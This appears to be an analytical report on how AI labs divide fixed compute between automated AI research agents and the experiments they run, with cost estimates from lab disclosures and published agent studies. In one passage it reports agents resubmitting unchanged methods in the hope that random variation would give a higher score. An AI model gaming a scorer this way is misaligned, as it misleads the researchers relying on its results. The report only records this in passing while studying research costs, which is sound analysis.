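# Dividing a fixed compute budget between automated AI researchers and their experiments

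## What a lab's compute has to pay for

In automated AI research, AI systems do the work of AI researchers: proposing ideas, writing code, running tests and interpreting the results. A lab that relies on it needs computing power, or compute, both to run the AI systems and to run the experiments they design. How the lab divides its limited compute between the two affects how much research it gets done, and so how far automation can speed up AI progress.

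A large AI model needs chips for training and for inference. In training, software feeds the model examples and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. A language model first trains on a vast body of text, which is called pretraining. Much of the post-training that follows is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In inference, the chips use the model's existing weights to compute a reply to a text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

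A common unit for the stock of chips is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100, which performs about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, uses this unit for most purposes but measures capacity for running AI agents by memory bandwidth. This is because generating text depends heavily on how fast a chip can fetch the model's weights. The inference chip that Dean projects for 2027 equals 100 H100s by arithmetic and 200 by bandwidth. Treating all chips as one stock is therefore slightly simplified, because chips can move between jobs but some suit running agents better than training.

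A human researcher is paid wages and uses chips only to run experiments. An automated researcher, meaning one running copy of an AI system that does research work a human would otherwise do, also uses chips to read, reason, code and call tools. The compute used for this work is called research inference. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats human labour, experimental compute and the inference compute that runs AI researchers as three separate inputs to AI research. Research inference was probably small before coding agents spread. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch announcement for a family of models, reports that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months, though it gives no starting level. By October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was spending $2,400 a day on coding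 agents, which is on the scale of a salary, according to company figures in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

### Six uses of the same chips

Dean divides a leading lab's compute among six uses.

| Use | What the chips do |
| --- | --- |
| Final training runs | Produce the models that the lab deploys |
| Synthetic data | Run existing models to write training material for new ones |
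| Experiments | Train and test models so that researchers learn something |
| Research inference | Run the automated researchers |
| Serving customers | Answer requests from outside the lab |
| Monitoring | Run models that check what other models read and write |

Before a final training run, labs run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data, test which ideas work, and train whole models that they never release, according to Denain and Wu (2026) in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI. Labs also do "derisking runs" to prepare for an expensive run. Epoch AI leaves these out when it estimates what final runs cost. They belong with the experiments, since their purpose is to find out whether the expensive run will work.

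The compute needed for monitoring grows with the number of agents. Dean assumes that roughly half of all text is checked by a model that uses about a tenth as much compute as the one it monitors, so a lab needs one extra chip for every twenty that serve customers or run automated researchers. Dean's list has no separate entry for safety testing before a release, which can also take a lot of compute. OpenAI spent about 700,000 hours of A100-equivalent chip time (the A100 is the H100's predecessor) on automated attacks against GPT‑5.6 before general release, equivalent to running about 80 such chips for a year. Customers need the same hardware, and OpenAI describes a "compute-constrained world" in which demand for models grows faster than capacity.

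This report is about the split between experiments and research inference, which together make up research compute. The other four uses matter here when chips move between them and research.

### Fixed hardware, improving software

Software progress is improvement in AI that needs no additional hardware. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, counts as software a model's design, training algorithm and data, as well as the scaffolding around it, such as the code that turns a language model into an agent with tools. Some of this progress lets a lab do the same thing with less compute, and some produces abilities that no earlier system had.

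Cunningham and colleagues measure algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. One simple version uses the compute needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. That amount fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a lab that makes its algorithms three times as efficient triples its effective compute without adding chips. This is an approximation, because some evidence suggests that algorithmic gains are larger for big models than for small ones.

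Once AI systems do the research, software progress also improves the researchers, who can then make further progress faster. A software intelligence explosion is software progress that keeps accelerating in this way while the hardware stays constant. Forethought explains the mechanism with a toy model in which one automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second needs three papers, which two researchers finish in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before it. If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last, the second needs six papers and three months, the third needs eighteen papers and four and a half months, and progress slows. Progress accelerates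 only if each doubling of efficiency needs less than twice as much work as the last.

In the toy model, every chip runs a researcher, and producing a paper requires no experiments. Real AI research does require experiments, and fixed compute limits how many can run in parallel. Forethought names this limit as one of two major obstacles to an explosion. The other is that training each new generation of AI can take months.

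Holding hardware constant is a modelling choice, and Forethought concedes that hardware will probably keep growing. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Hardware is held constant because the question is what happens over months, and chips and data centres take longer to add. Dean expects the production of high-bandwidth memory and the packaging that joins it to processors to limit growth in chip output to about 1.65-fold a year. More money would not easily change this. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and a faster build-out would, in Epoch AI's judgement, require dramatic economic changes. Cunningham and colleagues leave out of their main calculation the loop in which AI revenue funds more chips, partly for simplicity and partly because that loop works more slowly.

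Treating a lab's compute as fixed is a better approximation the faster software improves. Dean puts the growth of the leading lab's compute at 3.4-fold a year, or 36 percent in three months. Forethought estimates that software efficiency doubles about every six months, or grows 41 percent in three. At those rates, a calculation that ignored new chips would miss nearly half of the growth in effective compute. After full automation of AI research, however, Forethought's rough estimate is that software efficiency would double every month or two. It would then grow roughly threefold to eightfold in three months, and accounting for 36 percent more compute would be a minor correction.

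A single lab can increase its research compute somewhat more easily than the industry as a whole. It can rent capacity from another company, as Anthropic and Google do from SpaceX, or move chips from serving customers to research. Neither requires a new factory, but the lab cannot keep making such transfers indefinitely.

### Telling research inference from experiments

Experiments can use inference as well as training, so the split between automated researchers and their experiments differs from the split between inference and training. When a lab tests a new reinforcement learning method, for example, the chips spend much of their time generating the model's attempts at the tasks, which is inference. Denain and Wu assume for this reason that reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Counting all inference as the researchers' share would misclassify a large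 part of this experiment's compute.

When an agent tests a prompt, it is even harder to separate the agent's compute from the experiment's. The agent writes two versions of an instruction, sends each to a model a thousand times and compares the answers. Every step is inference, and the model under test may be another copy of the agent.

From here on, this report classifies compute by purpose. **Research inference is compute that produces the researcher's own work, and experiment compute is compute that runs the thing under study.** In the prompt test, the agent's drafting and comparing are research inference, and the two thousand trial answers are experiment compute. When an agent watches a training run for faults, the watching is research inference and the run is experiment compute. If an experiment uses a second model to grade its outputs, that model's compute is also experiment compute.

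The rule is hard to apply when the automated researchers are themselves the subjects of an experiment. For example, a lab might give half of them a new set of tools to see whether they get more done. Their compute would then both produce research and run the thing under study. It seems better to count this compute as research inference, because the lab would have used it for their work anyway.

Published categories only roughly match this rule. OpenAI's "internal coding inference" is close to research inference, though it may not include agents that do research other than coding. "Experimental compute" often covers more than experiments as defined here. Cunningham and colleagues use the term for all of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute except final training runs. Denain and Wu include synthetic data in that remainder, so figures for it are an upper limit on experiment compute.

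The shares can also depend on the unit of measurement. Denain and Wu measure spending, and they note that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Experiments can therefore account for a larger share of spending than of arithmetic operations. For a question about competition over chips, the natural measure is how long a job occupies them, since a chip that sits idle in a reserved cluster is still unavailable to anyone else.

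### Displacement and the ceiling

Whether more automated researchers would mean faster research is really two questions, and an answer to one does not settle the other.

Displacement is the loss of experiment compute to the agents. Its size depends on the share of research compute the agents already use. If a lab has 100,000 H100-equivalents for research and agents occupy 5,000 of them, doubling the number of agents takes 5,000 from the 95,000 that run experiments, a loss of about 5 percent. If the agents already occupy 40,000, doubling them takes 40,000 of the remaining 60,000, a loss of two thirds.

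The ceiling is the point at which more agents stop helping even if they take no compute from experiments. Before that point, extra agents might get more out of the existing experiment budget. Forethought suggests that abundant AI labour could catch bugs before a run starts, choose more promising experiments and stop a run as soon as the important results are in. If those improvements run out, additional agents can only wait for results. Cunningham and colleagues describe the same possibility as a bottleneck that appears when AI capabilities and experimental compute are strong complements, meaning that plenty of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. How strongly they complement each other is an empirical question, and economists express the answer as an elasticity of substitution.

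Forecasters sometimes give both reasons together. Dean holds the agents' share of a leading lab's compute at around 6 percent through 2027, on the ground that a higher share would bring an abundance of research labour and a lack of experiment compute. The lack of compute is displacement, and the abundance of labour matters only if something like a ceiling limits what extra labour can achieve. If software gains halve the compute needed to run an agent, the same number of agents occupies half as many chips and displacement shrinks, but the ceiling stays where it was unless the lab finds more compute for experiments or learns to get the same information from smaller ones.

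## What labs now spend on experiments and on internal agents

Outsiders have to use two kinds of evidence to estimate how a lab splits its compute between experiments and internal agents. Estimates of OpenAI's spending in 2024 and the stock-market filings of two Chinese labs show how much research spending goes to work other than final training runs. Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic released in September 2026 show how much their own staff use AI agents.

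### Final training runs and everything before them

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on inference. The estimate is based on press reports of documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, and its figures for the last quarter are projections. OpenAI owned few chips at the time, so these sums are cloud rent.

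To find how much of the $5 billion went to final training runs, Epoch AI estimated the training costs of the models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of those ranges gives about $390 million. For the other models, including GPT-4o, Epoch AI estimated the number of arithmetic operations in training and converted that to dollars. All the final runs came to about $500 million, a tenth of R&D compute spending, and GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of it.

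One company in one year might be unusual. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on R&D compute, and Denain and Wu used the filings to repeat the comparison. They matched each company's spending to the models it released about a quarter later, because a lab pays for a model some months before releasing it. They then costed each final run with the formula

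cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

where utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. A run of 10^24 operations on Nvidia H800 chips, at 25 percent utilization and $2 an hour, takes 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
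| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The percentages are less precise than they look. Denain and Wu drew 50,000 random combinations of utilization, price and operation count. Within each draw they applied the same utilization and price to every model, so an error in either shifts all the costs in the same direction. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run cost an estimated $18 million (median), with a 90 percent interval from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 percent (90 percent interval, 6.4 to 23.5 percent). That is an underestimate, because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves its experiments in the total.

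The published method also gives two conflicting utilization ranges for reinforcement learning, 5 to 20 percent in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. Using the lower range would raise the estimated cost of final runs and their share of spending. The estimate for Z.ai overstates that share, because the company's R&D figure covers rented compute but leaves out the hardware it owns.

None of this seems large enough to overturn the main finding that final runs take a minority of R&D compute. It is less clear whether the share depends on how far a lab is behind the frontier. A company that is behind can learn from others which ideas work and skip many experiments, so final runs should take a larger share of its compute. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai does not.

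### Why the press figure is one to three

The same investor documents also put OpenAI's 2024 expenses at $1 billion for research compute and $3 billion for training compute. By those figures, research took a quarter of the total, whereas by Epoch AI's figures, about nine tenths went to something other than final training runs. The difference matters because economists have used the one-to-three ratio in a regression on how researchers and compute combine.

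Part of the gap comes from accounting. OpenAI amortized its research compute over "multiple years", spreading the bill across several years' accounts, so the $1 billion is only a portion of what it spent. Epoch AI assumes a two-year schedule and therefore counts $2 billion. This assumption has little effect on final runs' share of R&D compute. Without amortization, R&D compute would total $4 billion and final runs would be about 12 percent of it. With a three-year schedule, the total would be $6 billion and the share 8 percent.

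Most of the gap comes from what OpenAI counts as "training". If final runs cost about $500 million, about $2.5 billion of the training expense went to other things, which could include derisking runs, models that OpenAI never released, and large experiments. OpenAI has not published how it separates training from research, so Epoch AI merges the two entries. If the research entry covers only experiments, then experiments took at least $2 billion of the $5 billion spent on R&D compute. The upper limit is $4.5 billion, which also includes synthetic data. Experiments therefore took between 40 and 90 percent of R&D compute in 2024. The top half of that range seems more likely to me, because a run that tests whether a method works at scale is an experiment even if OpenAI records it as training.

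### Agents inside OpenAI

In 2024, research inference was too small to matter for these sums. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 6 September, reports that by mid-August the median member of the company's research organisation was using more than $600 of agent inference a day. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes the line on the post's chart as near zero in February, about $50 in April, $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August.

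The $600 figure values the tokens at OpenAI's list price, which is what an outside customer would pay, although Fortune (2026) describes it as "computing costs". List prices normally include a margin. Epoch AI considered a 50 percent margin on inference plausible for 2024, and at that margin OpenAI would spend about $300 to produce $600 of tokens. When customers want more than a lab can serve, internal use also has a real cost in lost sales. But production cost better reflects how many chips the agents occupy, which is what matters for dividing compute between agents and experiments.

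Dollar spending can also rise without agents doing any more work. Willison's best guess is that spending jumped in late July because staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If that model's tokens had a higher list price, some of the jump reflects the price. Running time doesn't depend on token prices, and it rose steeply too. Until June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for about 25 hours per human workday (3.1 eight-hour workdays), roughly equivalent to one agent running around the clock for every researcher.

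So far there is no sign that this has crowded out experiments. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI's total compute also grew over that period and the count doesn't measure the size of the experiments.

### Agents inside Anthropic

Anthropic's main internal platform had about 30,000 agents working at any given moment in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). The count covers both research and engineering, and Anthropic did not publish what the agents cost.

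It is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figures. At roughly one agent running around the clock per researcher, 30,000 simultaneous agents would imply a research organisation of about 29,000 people. Either Anthropic runs many more agents per person or the two companies count differently, for example in how they treat an agent that is waiting for a job to finish. Anthropic screens each action before an agent carries it out, and it recorded more than a billion of these decisions in August, or about one per agent every 80 seconds, so the agents were not mostly dormant. But an action can take a few tokens or many thousands, so the number of chips running the 30,000 agents remains unknown.

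Anthropic published one breakdown of its research compute, between safety and everything else. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6 percent of the compute for all AI research and 12 percent of the compute for research that AI itself carried out. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes this as compute for "safety monitoring", which is narrower than the safety work in the other account. Neither percentage shows how compute was split between agents and experiments.

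### A rough split for OpenAI

OpenAI's figures support an estimate for mid-August 2026, starting from average agent use per researcher. The average is well above the median because the heaviest users spend so much, with the 90th percentile over $7,000 a day. Given the median and the 90th percentile, the average must be at least $940 a day, because the top tenth of researchers contributes at least $700 and the four tenths between those two points contribute at least $240. Fitting a lognormal distribution, a common shape for skewed quantities such as incomes, to the same two points gives an average of about $3,800.

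Estimating the research budget takes more guesswork. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025. Total compute that year was about $17 billion, a third of the $50 billion Epoch AI gives for 2026, so R&D took about 54 percent. The same share of $50 billion is $27 billion, or $24 billion after subtracting a tenth for final runs. The low case below uses the 2024 share of 74 percent, which makes the budget larger and the agents' share smaller. The high case assumes that R&D has fallen to 40 percent as customers use more of the chips.

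| | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average agent use per researcher per day, at list price | $940 | $3,800 | $3,800 |
| Days per year | 250 | 250 | 365 |
| Computing cost as a share of list price | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Yearly cost per 1,000 researchers | $0.12 billion | $0.48 billion | $1.4 billion |
| R&D compute without final runs, 2026 | $33 billion | $24 billion | $18 billion |
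| Agents' share per 1,000 researchers | 0.4% | 2% | 8% |

The number of researchers is the weakest input. OpenAI does not disclose it, so the table gives figures per 1,000 people. With 3,000 researchers, the middle estimate would be 6 percent. The average is the next weakest input, since a few extremely heavy users could push it above $3,800. The budget still includes synthetic data, so the agents' share of research compute alone is slightly higher than the table shows.

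Agents' share of compute had probably risen by October. TechRadar reported an October median of $2,400 a day, four times the August figure. If that figure uses the same prices and the distribution kept its shape, the middle estimate rises to about 8 percent per 1,000 researchers. This somewhat overstates the October share, because OpenAI was adding chips during the year and the budget in the table is a yearly average. By the middle estimates, doubling the agents of 1,000 researchers would have taken about 2 percent of experiment compute in August and about 9 percent in October. Displacement of experiments was minor in the summer of 2026, but a few more increases of that size would make it serious.

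### Disclosure of the shares

Both companies appear to have the data to calculate their split. OpenAI has published the growth of its coding-inference share, and only the starting level is missing. It also tracks chips by type of work. After it restricted work on Astra on 7 August, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning workloads it analysed fell by 59.2 percent in a week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the loss. Anthropic must have measured how much compute AI-run research used in order to calculate the safety share of that research.

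A more recent outside review has not filled the gap. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and reported on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026), METR found models improving at about twice the pace of a year earlier and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, and the company dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached conclusions, according to Globaia, a group that publishes charts of AI progress.

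Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and that other developers could use them to go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks. His argument is weaker for the compute split than for research methods, because rivals could not learn how to build anything from a percentage, though it would hint at how much Anthropic thinks agents are worth.

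Several proposals would make the split public or at least available to governments. Cunningham and colleagues list the fractions of R&D spending that go to humans, data, experimental compute and inference for R&D among the biggest unknowns that labs could resolve. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies track how they distribute compute and what share of R&D spending goes to capital. They consider both measures relatively easy for companies to collect. Because the data may be commercially sensitive, they suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and possibly publish only industry-wide totals. Meanwhile, outside groups could make estimates from public sources, as Epoch AI has done.

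The present evidence is "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI and Anthropic favour more disclosure in general terms. According to Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* (2026), OpenAI wants a law requiring labs to publicly track their progress toward self-improving AI, and Anthropic has urged other developers to publish measurements like its own. If labs published how they split compute between experiments and agents, they would have to agree on a unit for the figures to be comparable. If one lab valued its agents at list price and another at cost, a 50 percent margin would make the first lab's agents look twice as expensive for the same use of chips.

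## What present-day automated research systems cost to run

Several research projects have published enough about their costs to estimate how they split spending between agents and experiments. The agent spending is mainly per-token charges for using a model through its API, and the experiment spending is mainly rent for GPUs such as H100s.

The estimates below are based on a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour for every type of chip, within the $1.50 to $3 range that Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI's H100s. If a project published its GPU spending in dollars, the estimate uses that figure instead.

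### Five agents searching for two days

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, try to train unwanted behaviour out of small language models. Each team took one of ten problems, such as deception or sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. An agent read a shared literature survey and the results so far, chose a training method and wrote the code. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. A separate program scored the result, and the agent started on its next idea. The agents repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

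Each agent cost about $4 an hour in API inference, so a team of five running for 48 hours cost $960. A team scored roughly 150 methods. Training each one for half an hour took 75 GPU-hours in total, and scoring each one had a time budget of about half an hour. If scoring also occupied a whole GPU, a team's experiments used 150 GPU-hours and cost $300, or 31 cents for every dollar spent on inference. The whole search would then have cost about $1,260, or $8.40 per method scored.

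The ratio of GPU spending to token spending depends on which GPU time is counted. GPU time for training alone cost $150, or 16 cents per dollar of tokens. If each agent kept one H200 reserved for the full 48 hours, the cost was $480, or 50 cents per dollar of tokens. The lower figures apply to a lab where other jobs can use the GPU between training runs.

The token bill also doesn't exactly match research inference, because some benchmarks used a language model to grade answers, which counts as experiment compute. The $960 covers only the five agents. Four more agents wrote the first version of the literature survey, and Opus 4.8 monitors read the code for every method, so the full token bill was probably higher.

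Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human safety researchers for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. At the rates above, running five agents for that long costs about $128 in tokens and $40 in GPU time. The humans received $150 an hour for up to eight hours, so one idea could cost $1,200. The comparison favors the agents, because the humans had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents could try many and keep the best. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also inflates the winning score somewhat.

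### Two attempts at a conference paper

In that search, the agents had a score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a less structured task. They asked an agent to answer the central question of each of two unpublished papers by writing a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about controlling the personality traits of language models. The other was about detecting when changes in the data have made TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, unreliable. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

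Each agent had six days and $3,000 for tokens, plus a separate GPU budget of $500 for the personality paper and $100 for the TabPFN paper. The agents ran on Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies, and could delegate work to subagents. The personality project cost $1,130 in tokens and $392 in GPU time, while the TabPFN project cost $1,235 in tokens and $69 in GPU time. Experiments therefore cost about 35 cents per dollar of tokens in the personality project and about 6 cents in the TabPFN project.

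The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Together the projects spent $2,826 and produced no publishable paper, so their spending can't be used to calculate a cost per success. The agents did competent engineering, debugging their GPU machines and running hundreds of experiments without human help. The reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and experiments and to the conclusions the agents drew. The agents had dropped their more ambitious hypotheses after small, weak tests, with most of their time and money unspent, so their low spending on experiments isn't evidence that the questions could be answered for so little.

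Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol, in a mode that coordinates several agents. It spent its $3,000 token budget in just over two days, or about $60 an hour, compared with about $9 an hour for Opus 4.8. Most of that money went on testing hypotheses, and it began to scale up a candidate only near the end. The agent's paper had many of the same faults, although this time the agent did find a dataset with a real change in the data. With a different model and scaffold, the same research question cost more than twice as much in tokens, and the answer was not clearly better.

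### An $18,000 project without a breakdown

The split between agents and experiments is much harder to infer from a total cost alone. In April 2026, Anthropic described a project on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model's answers serve as training data for a stronger one. The project measured success by how much of the performance gap between the two models the training recovered. Two human researchers recovered 23 percent in seven days, and nine agents recovered 97 percent after five more days. Import AI's *Automating alignment research; safety study of a Chinese model; HiFloat4* (2026) reports that the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6. They worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in tokens and model training, or $22 per agent-hour.

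The published total could be split between tokens and experiments in very different ways. If tokens cost $4 per agent-hour, as they did in the August study, they came to $3,200. That would leave $14,800 for experiments, or $4.60 per dollar of tokens, which is enough to keep about nine GPUs busy for every agent. If each agent used only one GPU, experiments cost $1,600 and tokens $16,400, or 10 cents of experiments per dollar of tokens. Nine GPUs per agent would be a lot for a project whose larger model had only 4 billion parameters, so a token cost well above $4 per agent-hour seems more likely.

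In the table, P marks a published figure and D a derived one.

| | Chen and colleagues, one team | Kirgis and colleagues, personality paper | Kirgis and colleagues, TabPFN paper | Anthropic, April project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | 5 × Opus 4.8 (P) | Opus 4.8 with subagents (P) | Opus 4.8 with subagents (P) | 9 × Opus 4.6 (P) |
| Run length | Up to 48 hours (P) | 6 days (P) | 6 days (P) | 5 days (P) |
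| Token cost | $960 (D) | $1,130 (P) | $1,235 (P) | Not separated |
| GPU-hours | 150 on H200s (D) | About 200 (D) | About 35 (D) | Not separated |
| Experiment cost | $300 (D) | $392 (P) | $69 (P) | Not separated |
| Total | $1,260 (D) | $1,522 (D) | $1,304 (D) | $18,000 (P) |
| Experiment cost per $1 of tokens | $0.31 (D) | $0.35 (D) | $0.06 (D) | $0.10 to $4.60 (D) |
| Result | One selected method, better than the untrained model | Rejected paper | Rejected paper | 97% of the gap recovered |

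These runs are much longer than the ones researchers used to measure automated research in 2024. In RE-Bench, Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR compared agents with human experts, who made eight-hour attempts at seven research engineering tasks. One team in the August study worked for up to 240 agent-hours. Sakana AI's 2024 system, The AI Scientist, wrote whole papers, and one of three submissions from its 2025 successor passed the acceptance threshold of a conference workshop. The two rejected papers in the table failed a harder test, which was review by people who had already worked on the same unpublished question.

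### Chips per agent

A simple formula accounts for the differences in the table:

experiment cost per dollar of tokens = (GPUs in use per agent × price per GPU-hour) ÷ token cost per agent-hour

At $2 per GPU-hour and $4 in tokens per agent-hour, the ratio of experiment cost to token cost is half the number of GPUs each agent uses on average. With two GPUs per agent, experiments and tokens cost the same. The August team averaged about 0.6 GPUs per agent, which gives the 31 cents of experiments per dollar of tokens. The personality project averaged 1.4 GPUs per agent, counting each OpenClaw agent and its subagents as one, but its tokens cost nearly $8 per agent-hour, so its ratio was almost the same.

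The formula also gives a rough cost for simple systems. In autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model and tests each change on a single GPU. Running the GPU all day costs $48. Running an agent at $4 an hour for the same time costs $96, so experiments would cost 50 cents per dollar of tokens. If the agent mostly waited for results, it would use fewer tokens, and experiments would cost more per dollar of tokens.

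The size of the model under study largely determines how many GPUs an agent needs. Chen and colleagues also ran 12 agents for a week on Qwen2.5-72B, which has 72 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its weights alone take up 144 gigabytes, slightly more than one H200 can hold, and training usually needs much more memory than that. The agents worked for about 2,000 hours in total, so their tokens cost about $8,000 at the same hourly rate of $4. If each agent kept a standard eight-GPU machine busy, the experiments would cost about $32,000, or $4 per dollar of tokens. The GPU count is an assumption, but the estimate shows that the ratio can rise more than tenfold while the models are still well below the frontier.

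The ratio can also differ enormously between two uses of the same system, depending on the type of test. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, uses a language model to propose changes to programs, scores each candidate automatically and builds on the best ones. A candidate solution to a mathematical problem may take seconds to check on an ordinary processor, while a change to a training method needs a training run.

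The cost per result is hard to interpret without some idea of what the result is worth. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) notes that AlphaEvolve's discoveries cut the training time of a large language model by 1 percent. GPT-4.5's final training run cost roughly $390 million on Epoch AI's assumptions. A 1 percent saving on a run that expensive would be worth $3.9 million, enough to pay for about 3,000 searches like the ones in the August study.

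### Search, long contexts and failures

Repeated attempts don't change the ratio if each involves the same amount of reasoning and training. But many ideas never get as far as training, which lowers the ratio. In one set of runs on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help), the agents in Chen and colleagues' study proposed 1,188 methods and trained and scored 453. The other 62 percent used tokens but hardly any experiment compute. Repeating an experiment to check a result raises the ratio, because the code already exists and the agent only has to start the run. The personality project's agent did this when it repeated a negative finding on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using about seven GPU-hours per repetition.

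Long transcripts make agents more expensive. A language model has no memory between calls, so the scaffold sends the transcript again whenever the agent takes another step. If each step adds s tokens, the model reads

s × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

tokens over n steps. With 2,000 tokens per step, a session of 100 steps ends with a transcript of 200,000 tokens, but the model has read 10.1 million in total. Five sessions of 20 steps add the same amount of new text and require only 2.1 million tokens of reading. Chen and colleagues used this approach. Their agents started a fresh session for each method and kept a file of notes on what they had tried. Providers can also store the processed transcript and charge less for reading it again, which reduces the cost of long sessions but doesn't remove it.

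A bug in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN project and five in the personality project, and after each one the agent used tokens to reconstruct its situation from its files. The model's reasoning also used tokens, but trial runs with it turned off produced weaker literature reviews and much worse writing.

Failures can add to spending on either the agent or its experiments. In the TabPFN project, four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent used tokens to find the fault. In the personality project, the agent ran three A100s for nine hours in a last attempt at a positive result, but the method failed. At $2 an hour, those 27 GPU-hours cost $54, about a seventh of the project's GPU spending, though A100s usually rent for less. A failed method can still be informative. The clearest waste was in the August study, where 26 of 1,601 attempts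 resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that random variation would give it a higher score.

A project that reserves GPUs for a fixed period pays for idle hours if its agent stops early and nobody prompts it to continue. PostTrainBench is a benchmark in which agents fine-tune small language models (train them further for a particular purpose) within a fixed time. According to a note on its leaderboard, someone had to prompt GPT‑5.5 to continue each time it stopped early.

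The ratio also depends on the margin in API prices. If that margin were 50 percent, which Epoch AI considered plausible for 2024, the tokens in the August study would cost Anthropic $480 to produce. Experiments would then cost 63 cents per dollar of research inference instead of 31. The correction is probably smaller, because GPU rental prices also include a margin for the cloud company.

### Small models and capped experiments

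The public projects study small models, which makes their experiments unusually cheap. The main experiments in the August study used target models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the April project used models with 0.5 and 4 billion. PostTrainBench uses models with 1.7 to 4 billion, according to Clark's *Automating AI Research*. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also describes an Anthropic test in which a model speeds up the training of a small language model that runs only on CPUs. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) presents a benchmark designed for a GPU with 12 gigabytes of memory, 12 to 24 hours of work and a budget of $10 to $20. Renting an H100 for 24 hours would cost $48 by itself.

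The designers of these projects also capped the experiments. Chen and colleagues limited training to about half an hour and used smaller versions of benchmarks that took too long to run. Kirgis and colleagues set the GPU budgets with help from the papers' authors, who had used far more GPU-hours for their own research. The ratios in the table therefore reflect these limits. They don't show how agents would divide a shared budget if they could choose, or which division would produce the most research.

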